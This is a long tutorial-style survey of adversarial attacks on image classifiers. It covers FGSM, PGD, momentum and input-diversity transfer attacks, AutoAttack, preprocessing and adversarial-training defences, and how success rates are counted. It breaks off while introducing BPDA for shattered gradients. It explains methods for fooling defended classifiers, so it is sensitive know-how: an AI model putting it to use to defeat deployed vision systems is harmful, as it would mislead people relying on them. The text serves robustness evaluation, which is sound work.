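# White-Box and Transfer-Based Attacks Against Defended Image Classifiers

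## White-box attacks, transfer attacks and the defences they meet

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make it return the wrong label, even when a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Oddly, the same adversarial example often fools several networks with different designs or different training data. This was already known when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set out to explain the effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

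In a white-box attack, the attacker computes a perturbation directly from the classifier's internals. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to those internals computes the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and submits the result unchanged to the target. Defenders use filters that clean the image before classification and training procedures that make the network itself more robust. Some of these defences weaken transfer attacks far more than white-box attacks, and others appear to do the reverse.

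### Losses, gradients and budgets

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ raw scores, called logits. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an image with true label $y$, usually the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the true label. The loss is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows as $p_y$ shrinks.

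During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, and the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same algorithm can compute how the loss would change with each pixel value. This list of slopes, one per pixel value, is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to change the pixels in ways that increase the loss.

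Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Papers therefore set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, usually the most that any single pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1 (the "$\ell_\infty$ norm" of the perturbation). One step of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255 on that scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Transfer studies often allow 16/255. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but argue that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

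Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must output a label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, but they can be more informative on ImageNet because, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. Most comparisons between white-box and transfer attacks nonetheless use untargeted attacks.

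### From one gradient step to many

The simplest gradient attack follows from treating the loss as a straight line. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss in pixel $i$. Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, and each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction of its slope:

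$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It costs a single gradient computation.

A made-up classifier for three-pixel images shows the arithmetic. Its score is $s = 4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.2$, and it outputs "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. A cat picture with pixels (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) scores 0.30, which the logistic formula turns into a 57% probability of "cat". To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the score by decreasing the first and third pixels and increasing the second. With a budget of 0.05 per pixel, the picture becomes (0.45, 0.55, 0.45). The score falls by 0.05 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.45 to −0.15, the probability of "cat" falls to 46%, and the label changes to "dog".

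That sum over weights makes images easy to attack. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, the score can move by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it against a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99%, with a large budget of 0.25.

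Deep networks are not linear, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which for this kind of budget just means clipping: any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. (Strictly, the attacker is climbing the loss. The name comes from descending its negative.)

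Suppose that changing one pixel by $a$ and another by $b$ changes the loss by $2a + b - 30ab$, and that each pixel can change by at most 0.10. Both slopes are positive at the starting point, so FGSM moves to (0.10, 0.10), where the gain is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. PGD with steps of 0.05 first moves to (0.05, 0.05). The slope for the second pixel is negative there, so the next step leads to (0.10, 0.00). In the next two steps, clipping holds the first pixel at 0.10 while the second falls to −0.10. The gain at (0.10, −0.10) is 0.40, the maximum within the budget. A run that started at (−0.10, 0.10) would stay there with a gain of only 0.20, because both slopes at that corner point out of the permitted region.

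To avoid such traps, PGD normally starts from a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators run it from several. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) is nearly the same attack but starts at the clean image. It often uses a step size of $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that this choice makes clipping to the budget unnecessary, since $T$ such steps cannot exceed it.

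Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well PGD finds the worst perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different local maxima with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture was reasonable for the networks they examined but proved too optimistic in general.

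Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to two choices, one of which was the fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of $2\epsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stalled.

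The other choice was the loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the right label, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying every logit by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

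where $z_y$ is the logit of the true label, $r$ is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Any constant multiplier cancels. The loss turned out to matter more than the step size. Across the 43 defended models in one comparison, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly) of 54.84%. Auto-PGD on the same loss brought it to 54.00%, and Auto-PGD on the DLR loss to 48.53%.

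AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines four attacks: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy; a targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and colleagues run each attack only on the images that the previous ones failed on. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

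### The same optimisation on another network

The basic transfer attack, as written in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), is the PGD update above with the surrogate's loss in place of the target's. The attacker runs it to the end and submits the final image to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the usual restriction, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate's parameters and gradients, has no access to the target's, and cannot query the target while computing the perturbation. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) also ran AutoAttack on surrogates and used the results as one of nine transfer attacks.

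Unlike in white-box and transfer attacks, the attacker in a query attack sends the target many trial images and uses the returned scores or labels to improve the next one. One example is Square Attack, which AutoAttack runs with 5,000 queries per image. Query attacks matter here mainly as a check on the other two.

Plain iterative attacks transfer poorly, and the two-pixel example shows why. The surrogate again has the curved loss, $2a + b - 30ab$, while the target has the same initial slopes but no bend, so its loss changes by $2a + b$. The FGSM perturbation (0.10, 0.10) gained nothing on the surrogate but gains 0.30 on the target. The PGD perturbation (0.10, −0.10) gained 0.40 on the surrogate but gains only 0.10 on the target, because it exploited a bend that only the surrogate has. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data.

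In real networks, too, a stronger white-box attack can transfer less well. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and tested the resulting images on its successor, Inception v4. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on every image and Inception v4 on 22.8%. FGSM, a much weaker white-box attack, fooled Inception v4 on 28.2%. I-FGSM's success on other networks gradually fell as they raised the number of steps from one to ten.

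Their explanation is that networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but not identical ones. Each has odd pockets of error that others lack, and an attack that greedily follows the gradient tends to drop into one. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along that instead:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

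The division puts gradients from different steps on a common scale, and the decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, so that every past gradient counts equally. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 over four steps, I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it started. The running totals are 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, so MI-FGSM moves it up all four times. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive updates point in more consistent directions with momentum than without. The example also illustrates their other explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger overall perturbation within the same per-pixel limit, which may help by itself.

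Random transformations of the input attack the overfitting from another side. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed the idea from data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of images so that a network cannot memorise them. In their attack, DI-FGSM, the gradient at each step comes from a transformed copy of the current image:

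$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(T(x_t;p),y))\right\}.$$

With probability $p$, normally one half, $T$ enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and pads it with zeros at random positions to exactly 330. Otherwise it leaves the image alone. A perturbation that raises the loss only for one exact alignment of pixels gains little under this regime. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, input diversity lifted the success of I-FGSM from 14.8% to 35.5%, and combining it with momentum gave 63.9%. (These rates are not directly comparable with Dong and colleagues' figures, since the images and the budget differ.)

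The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) repeated these comparisons with a different pair of networks. Both studies in the table used 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate), Dong and colleagues | Inception v4 (target), Dong and colleagues | ResNet-50 (surrogate), Wang and colleagues | VGG-16 (target), Wang and colleagues |
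|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 36.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 57.9 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | – | – | 98.7 | 71.0 |

Wang and colleagues' formula counts every image that the target misclassifies, including any that VGG-16 would have got wrong without an attack. The ranking of the attacks is therefore more reliable than their exact success rates. Newer methods succeed much more often. OPS, the strongest single-surrogate attack in their tables of gradient and input-transformation methods, applies random operations and perturbations at each step. It fooled seven undefended networks it had not been computed on at rates between 90.6% and 98.8%. Transfer attacks with a large budget have thus come close to white-box success against undefended targets.

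Input diversity can weaken a transfer attack when the surrogate has undergone adversarial training. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that, averaged over four ImageNet targets, it raised success from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one. They tentatively suggest that resizing always distorts the gradient somewhat, and that averaging away noise does little to compensate when the surrogate's gradient has little noise to begin with. An evaluator who leaves input diversity on by default can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

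### Defences

A preprocessing defence puts a step $g$ in front of an existing classifier $f$, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$. Athalye and colleagues note that typically $g(x) \approx x$. The step should barely alter a clean image but disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. JPEG compression and random resizing are common choices. These defences are easy to add because the classifier needs no retraining.

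Purification preprocesses images with a generative model. The defender trains the model on clean images and uses it to reconstruct each input, hoping the reconstruction keeps the image's content and removes the perturbation. DiffPure, one of the defences in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, uses a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images step by step. Purification takes much more computation per image than compression does.

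Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights instead. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's task of finding the worst perturbation for the current weights $\theta$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the trainer approximates the inner maximisation with a few steps of PGD on each batch. An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM and cut the error rate on FGSM-perturbed handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though resistance to a one-step attack does not guarantee resistance to a stronger one.

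### What the attacker knows, and what follows from it

Any claim that a defence works assumes a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goals and capabilities are mostly set by the target label and the budget, but researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume. Fenaux and colleagues regard white-box attacks as unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their parameters. They also note that limits on the number of queries make query attacks less effective, which leaves transfer as the practical threat. Carlini and colleagues would have defenders assume complete knowledge anyway, following the old cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure when its design is public. These positions are compatible because the first concerns which attack is likely and the second concerns what a defender may safely claim.

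A white-box attacker must have full knowledge of the defence as well as the classifier. An attacker who differentiates through the bare classifier $f$ and then submits the result to the defended system $f(g(x))$ has attacked a different function from the one in use. Papers sometimes report this as a white-box result, but by the definitions here it is a transfer attack with an unusually close surrogate. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes this as a common way to evaluate defences and explains that the defended system can look robust merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the original model. The only thing a white-box attacker may not know is the outcome of fresh random choices. For a defence that resizes images at random, Athalye and colleagues give the attacker the distribution of sizes but not the size drawn.

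With the definitions fixed, a simple argument ranks the two kinds of attack. Write $F$ for the whole defended system and $\delta_T$ for the perturbation that some transfer attack produces for image $x$. A white-box attacker can obtain or train a surrogate, compute the same $\delta_T$, and use it whenever nothing better turns up. So for every image,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[F(x+\delta)\neq y] \;\ge\; \mathbf{1}[F(x+\delta_T)\neq y],$$

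where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The best white-box attack cannot do worse than any transfer attack, provided that both face the same images, budget and goal. For a randomised defence the same reasoning applies to the average over its random draws.

The inequality holds for each image, so it is stronger than a comparison of averages. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on 30 images out of 100, a transfer attack fools it on 40, and 10 images are in both groups. The white-box attacker can test both perturbations on a copy of the target and keep whichever works, succeeding on at least 60% of the images. This is why Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to record the strongest attack for each image separately.

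The argument does not cover PGD, AutoAttack or any other named algorithm, because these only try to reach the maximum on the left-hand side and can fall short. An image may still be vulnerable after an attack on it fails, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. If a transfer attack beats PGD on a defended classifier, PGD has missed perturbations that exist, often because the defence has made the gradients useless to it, an effect called gradient masking. The result does not mean that the defence has made the classifier safer against attackers who know more about it.

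White-box attacks usually lower accuracy more than black-box attacks do, as expected. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. But Croce and colleagues found the reverse on one model while compiling their leaderboard. Square Attack, a black-box attack that relies on queries to the model, reduced robust accuracy to 18.50%, more than 10 percentage points below the level that AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had reached. They took this gap as a sign that 18.50% was still too high and reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which reduced robust accuracy to 7.40%.

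## How success against a defended classifier is measured

The argument that the best white-box attack cannot do worse than a transfer attack depends on both having the same images, perturbation budget and goal. Published results rarely meet that condition. Researchers who test defences against white-box attacks on ImageNet usually follow the RobustBench leaderboard, with its budget of 4/255, and report robust accuracy. Researchers who develop transfer attacks usually allow 16/255 and report an attack success rate, but disagree about which images that rate should include. Comparing results between the two literatures therefore reveals little.

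### Budget and goal

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) follows common practice in using a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the leaderboard's. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses 8/255 to keep the perturbations almost imperceptible.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how much this choice matters. They computed seven attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on three other undefended networks (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B), using 500 images that every network classified correctly before the attack. They then repeated the test with a smaller budget and with a targeted goal. The table gives the average success rate (%) on the three targets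 for five of the attacks, with the success rate on the ResNet-50 in brackets.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 (100.0) | 2.8 (100.0) | 0.0 (99.4) |
| MEF | 49.4 (100.0) | 8.6 (100.0) | 1.6 (61.8) |
| AWT | 50.2 (100.0) | 8.1 (99.4) | 0.0 (13.6) |
| BFA | 51.4 (100.0) | 6.9 (99.8) | 0.6 (27.0) |
| OPS | 71.9 (99.8) | 14.3 (96.4) | 11.7 (100.0) |

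The success rate of OPS, the strongest of the seven attacks, fell from 71.9% to 14.3% when the perturbation budget shrank from 16/255 to 4/255, although none of the targets had a defence. A useless defence tested at 4/255 would therefore appear to cut the success rate by four fifths if the result were compared with the published rate for OPS at 16/255.

The smaller budget barely affected success on the surrogate, so white-box results on undefended networks don't show how much the budget matters. The budget also affects white-box attacks on defended networks. In the same study, white-box PGD fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images at a budget of 4/255 and 88.2% at 16/255.

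Wang, Zheng and colleagues prefer the small budget because they suspect that some successes at 16/255 come from damage to the image rather than from a weakness the networks share. Their own PGD result suggests that damage alone rarely fools a network, since PGD fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time with the same budget. But perturbations within the same budget can do different amounts of damage. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks with PGD at 16/255 and found that all 23 produced perturbations that were easier to see than PGD's.

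Requiring an attack to produce a chosen label is another way to screen out success that comes only from damaging the image. Zhao and colleagues explain that many directions, even random ones, can push an image to some wrong label, but reaching a chosen label requires a specific direction. With 1,000 classes, an attack will seldom hit the chosen one by luck. OPS had a targeted success rate of 11.7%, while the other six attacks had rates of 1.6% or less.

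Targeted attacks can transfer more often than the 11.7% figure suggests. Even on their own surrogate, BFA and AWT reached the chosen label for only 27.0% and 13.6% of images, so much of their failure occurred before any transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also list ten steps for their attacks on classifiers, whereas the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gives targeted attacks 300. In that benchmark, L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, reached the chosen label for between 41.5% and 93.6% of images on seven undefended networks that were not used to compute the attack.

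The choice of surrogate also affects the success rate. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed OPS on an undefended ConvNeXt-B instead of the ResNet-50, its average success at 16/255 rose from 71.9% to 95.5%, though the set of targets was slightly different. With an adversarially trained surrogate, even plain PGD reached 78.5%.

Other details of the test setup have a smaller effect on the results. Many image classifiers resize and crop a picture first, but some transfer studies leave this step out. When Li and colleagues restored it, the average accuracy of ten networks under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that researchers often test perturbations as unrounded decimal values, although a real attacker would have to save an image file. Saving the file rounds pixels to whole brightness steps, which can move a pixel by up to half a step. That is an eighth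 of the perturbation budget at 4/255 and a thirty-second at 16/255.

### Images that were wrong from the start

No classifier labels every clean image correctly, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Studies differ in how they treat images that the classifier mislabels before any attack.

Suppose a defended classifier labels 600 of 1,000 clean images correctly. An attack turns 40 of those 600 wrong. Of the 400 images that were already wrong, 50 switch to a different wrong label, 10 become right by accident, and 340 keep the label they had. The success rate depends on the counting rule:

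| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong label after the attack | 430 / 1,000 | 43.0% |
| Every changed label | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Wrong labels among images that were right before | 40 / 600 | 6.7% |

Robust accuracy in this example is 56%. The original image lies within the perturbation budget, so an image that the classifier misclassifies before the attack never counts as robust, even if the attack happens to correct the prediction.

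Published studies use all three rules. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every wrong label. The formula in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a study of black-box attacks on the leaderboard's defences, counts changed labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues keep only images that all the systems in a comparison classify correctly. Zhao and colleagues also selected images, but only required four undefended networks to classify them correctly, and then counted every wrong label when they tested nine defences. If a defence misclassified some of those images without any perturbation, those errors were included in the attack's score.

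Li and colleagues also selected images that all ten of their target networks classified correctly, but they report accuracy under attack instead of a success rate. They explain that a reasonable success rate often requires every target to classify the clean images correctly, which makes it awkward to add new targets later. Images that all ten networks classify correctly are probably easier than average, and an attack may need a larger perturbation to cause errors on them. Success rates measured on such images may therefore be somewhat too low for images in general.

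Djilani and colleagues provide a real example of how much the rule matters. For one adversarially trained ResNet-50 they list a robust accuracy of 34.96%, which means that the network fails on 65.04% of images under AutoAttack. Elsewhere they give AutoAttack's success rate on the same network as 43.84%. The two figures fit together if the network gets about 62% of clean images right and the success rate covers only those, since 62.3% × (1 − 0.4384) is about 35%. (If the success rate covers all images, as their formula implies, the clean accuracy would have to be about 79%, which is implausibly high for a network of this kind.)

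### Why weak attacks seem to succeed 40% of the time

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers more than a hundred transfer attacks and counts any wrong label as a success, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. One of its targets is an adversarially trained ImageNet network that Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020.

I-FGSM, which transfers badly, scored 39.7% against the adversarially trained network and between 7.5% and 36.5% against the seven undefended networks other than the ResNet-50 surrogate. Taken at face value, these results make adversarial training look harmful, because the defended network appears easier to fool than any of those seven.

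Scores against the adversarially trained network also vary little between attacks. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, 17 scored between 39.7% and 42.1% against it. The same 17 scored between 36.5% and 74.9% against the undefended VGG-16. If the attacks were causing most of the defended network's errors, the stronger attacks should have caused many more errors than the weaker ones. More likely, the network misclassifies a large share of the 1,000 images even without an attack.

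With the error rate on clean images, $c$, it would be easy to correct a published success rate $s$. Ignoring the few images that an attack corrects by accident, the share of initially correct images that the attack spoils is

$$s' = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

The benchmark does not give this network's clean error, $c$, so it has to be inferred. The lowest untargeted score against the network is 38.4%, from the ADA attack. A perturbation may correct a few mistakes by luck but is unlikely to correct many, so $c$ is probably not much higher than 38.4%. If $c$ is close to that figure, MI-FGSM added only about two percentage points of error to reach its published 40.6%.

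The clean error could be lower, because large perturbations of almost any kind can reduce a network's accuracy somewhat. Djilani and colleagues tested a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern added to every image, on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It succeeded on 1.0% of images at a budget of 4/255 and on 9.9% in another test. They do not state the budget for the second test, but the other results suggest it was much larger. If the weakest attacks in the benchmark do similar damage, the clean error would be nearer 30%. The table applies the correction under both assumptions, with values in per cent.

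| Attack | Published success | Corrected, if clean error is 38.4% | Corrected, if clean error is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 41.4 | 4.9 | 16.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 36.5 | 44.1 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 52.6 | 58.3 |

Even assuming the lower clean error, about three quarters of MI-FGSM's published successes are mistakes the network would have made without an attack. Subtracting these mistakes matters much less for OPS and for DRA, which fine-tunes its surrogate before attacking. Both caused substantial additional errors under either assumption about clean error, so the defence did not stop transfer attacks altogether at this budget.

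The targeted results support this reading, because a classifier's mistake on a clean image is almost never the label the attacker chose. Of the 25 targeted attacks in the benchmark, 24 scored between 0.0% and 0.3% against the adversarially trained network, including L2T, which did very well against undefended networks. The exception, OPS, scored 45.2%, more than twice its 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16. The benchmark includes no explanation, but an error or a different counting rule seems more likely than a real success, so the result should carry little weight until someone repeats the test.

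Testing only images that the defended model already classifies correctly keeps its existing errors from counting as successful attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues screened their images this way when they transferred their seven attacks from an undefended ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one, and success ranged from 0.4% to 2.2% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. These rates differ from the benchmark's partly because the budget was smaller. Both networks have the same architecture, so a shared architecture is not enough to make attacks transfer.

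The counting rule can also distort comparisons between defences. In the benchmark, MI-FGSM scores 13.3% against DiffPure and three times that against adversarial training, but much of the gap may come from differences in how often the two systems misclassify clean images.

### The share of success retained

A low transfer rate against a defended network can mean that the perturbation failed to carry over or that the network is hard to fool by any method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues separate these cases with a normalised transfer rate, $T/W$, where $T$ is the success rate of a transferred attack on the target and $W$ is the success rate of the same attack computed on the target itself. If a white-box attack fools a target on 20% of images and the transferred version fools it on 10%, the normalised rate is 50%.

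The normalised rate, which is an attack's transfer successes divided by its white-box successes, depends heavily on how strong the attack is in its white-box form. When transferred from the undefended ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained one, PGD succeeded on 2 of the 500 images, compared with 161 as a white-box attack, so its normalised rate is 1.2%. P2FA, which attacks the network's internal features, succeeded on 3 images by transfer and only 10 as a white-box attack. Its normalised rate is 30%, although it succeeded by transfer on only one more image than PGD. Dividing by the strongest available white-box result would avoid this distortion.

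The normalised rate compares two attacks on one target. To find out what a defence does to each kind of attack, it is more direct to compare the target with and without the defence. From here on, the main comparison is the share of success retained:

$$R = \frac{\text{success against the defended classifier}}{\text{success against the undefended classifier}}.$$

Measurements on the defended and undefended classifiers should use the same budget, goal and images, limited to images that both classify correctly without an attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker submits the same perturbations to both classifiers, while in a white-box attack, the attacker computes new perturbations for each.

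The results of Djilani and colleagues at 4/255 give a rough example, in which the defence hurt a transfer attack far more than it hurt AutoAttack. The transfer attack, LGV, trains its surrogate further to collect varied networks. It succeeded on 90.11% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 and on 2.92% against an adversarially trained one, so it retained 3.2% of its success. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% against the defended network. It retained about 44% of its success if it fools the undefended network on practically every image, as white-box PGD did in the test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues.

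The two measures are closely related. Write $T_u$ and $W_u$ for transfer and white-box success on the undefended classifier, and $T_d$ and $W_d$ for success on the defended one. Then

$$\frac{R_{\text{transfer}}}{R_{\text{white-box}}} = \frac{T_d/T_u}{W_d/W_u} = \frac{T_d/W_d}{T_u/W_u}.$$

A defence therefore hurts transfer more than white-box attacks exactly when adding it lowers the normalised transfer rate.

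The share of success an attack retains against a defended network is only as reliable as the success rates used to calculate it. If every wrong label counts as a success, MI-FGSM appears to retain 70% of its success in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, with VGG-16 as the undefended comparison (40.6 divided by 57.9). Correcting for the defended network's 38.4% error rate on clean images lowers that figure to about 6%, or slightly more if VGG-16's rate is corrected in a similar way. The undefended baseline can also differ between studies. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer standard versions of ResNet, trained with stronger data augmentation, are somewhat more robust than the old ones.

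The share of success that an attack retains against a defence is unstable when the attack rarely succeeds against the undefended model. At 4/255, PGD transferred from the ResNet-50 to the undefended ViT-B on only seven of 500 images (1.4%), so one success more or less against a defended version would change the share retained by 14 percentage points. At large budgets, a defence can weaken an attack without reducing its success rate. White-box PGD retained about 32% of its success against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255 and about 88% at 16/255, so the share retained describes a defence only at the budget tested.

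The ratio also doesn't measure how dangerous an attack remains or how much accuracy the defence loses on clean images. An attack whose success rate falls from 4% to 2% retains half its success, while one that falls from 100% to 20% retains only a fifth, but the second is still the greater threat. A defence can also misclassify 40% of clean images without making the ratio worse. The raw success rates and clean accuracy are therefore still needed alongside the ratio.

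A transfer attack can also retain a larger share of its original success than a white-box attack without indicating a flawed evaluation. Suppose a defence cuts white-box success from 100% to 40% and transfer success from 20% to 16%. The white-box attack retains 40% of its original success and the transfer attack retains 80%, but the white-box attack is still stronger. The result is suspicious only when the transfer attack's raw success rate on the defended classifier is higher, which suggests that the white-box test was too weak and underestimated the share a white-box attack can retain.

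## Defences that hide gradients from white-box attacks

Gradient masking lets a defence defeat a white-box attack without removing any of the classifier's errors. If the gradients that PGD follows are zero, random or misleading, PGD can end on an image that the classifier still labels correctly, even though a perturbation well within the budget would cause a misclassification. A transfer attack may still find that perturbation because it uses gradients from a surrogate model.

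Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. The gradients of these defences may be missing or incorrect ("shattered"), may depend on random choices ("stochastic"), or may become extremely small or extremely large during a long computation ("vanishing" or "exploding"). A network can also learn to mask its gradients without anyone intending it.

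### Shattered gradients

JPEG compression represents small blocks of an image as mixtures of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive operations, so one rounding step in front of a classifier can give the attacker a gradient of zero for every pixel, even if the classifier itself is vulnerable.

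Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argued in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. They expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They tested JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling, reducing pixel values to 3 bits, and two more elaborate methods. Total variance minimisation discards about half the pixels at random and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture using 5-by-5-pixel patches from a database of a million clean patches, so no pixel in the result comes directly from the attacker.

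The chain rule shows where the damage occurs. For a preprocessing step $g$ and a classifier $f$,

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_v L(f(v),y)\big|_{v=g(x)},$$

where $J_g$ is the table of slopes of each output pixel of $g$ with respect to each input pixel. The right-hand factor is the ordinary gradient of the bare classifier, and it works perfectly well. Only $J_g$ is useless.

Athalye and colleagues' repair, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), exploits the fact that a preprocessing step barely alters a clean image. If $g(x) \approx x$, the slopes of $g$ should on average resemble those of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker therefore drops $J_g$:

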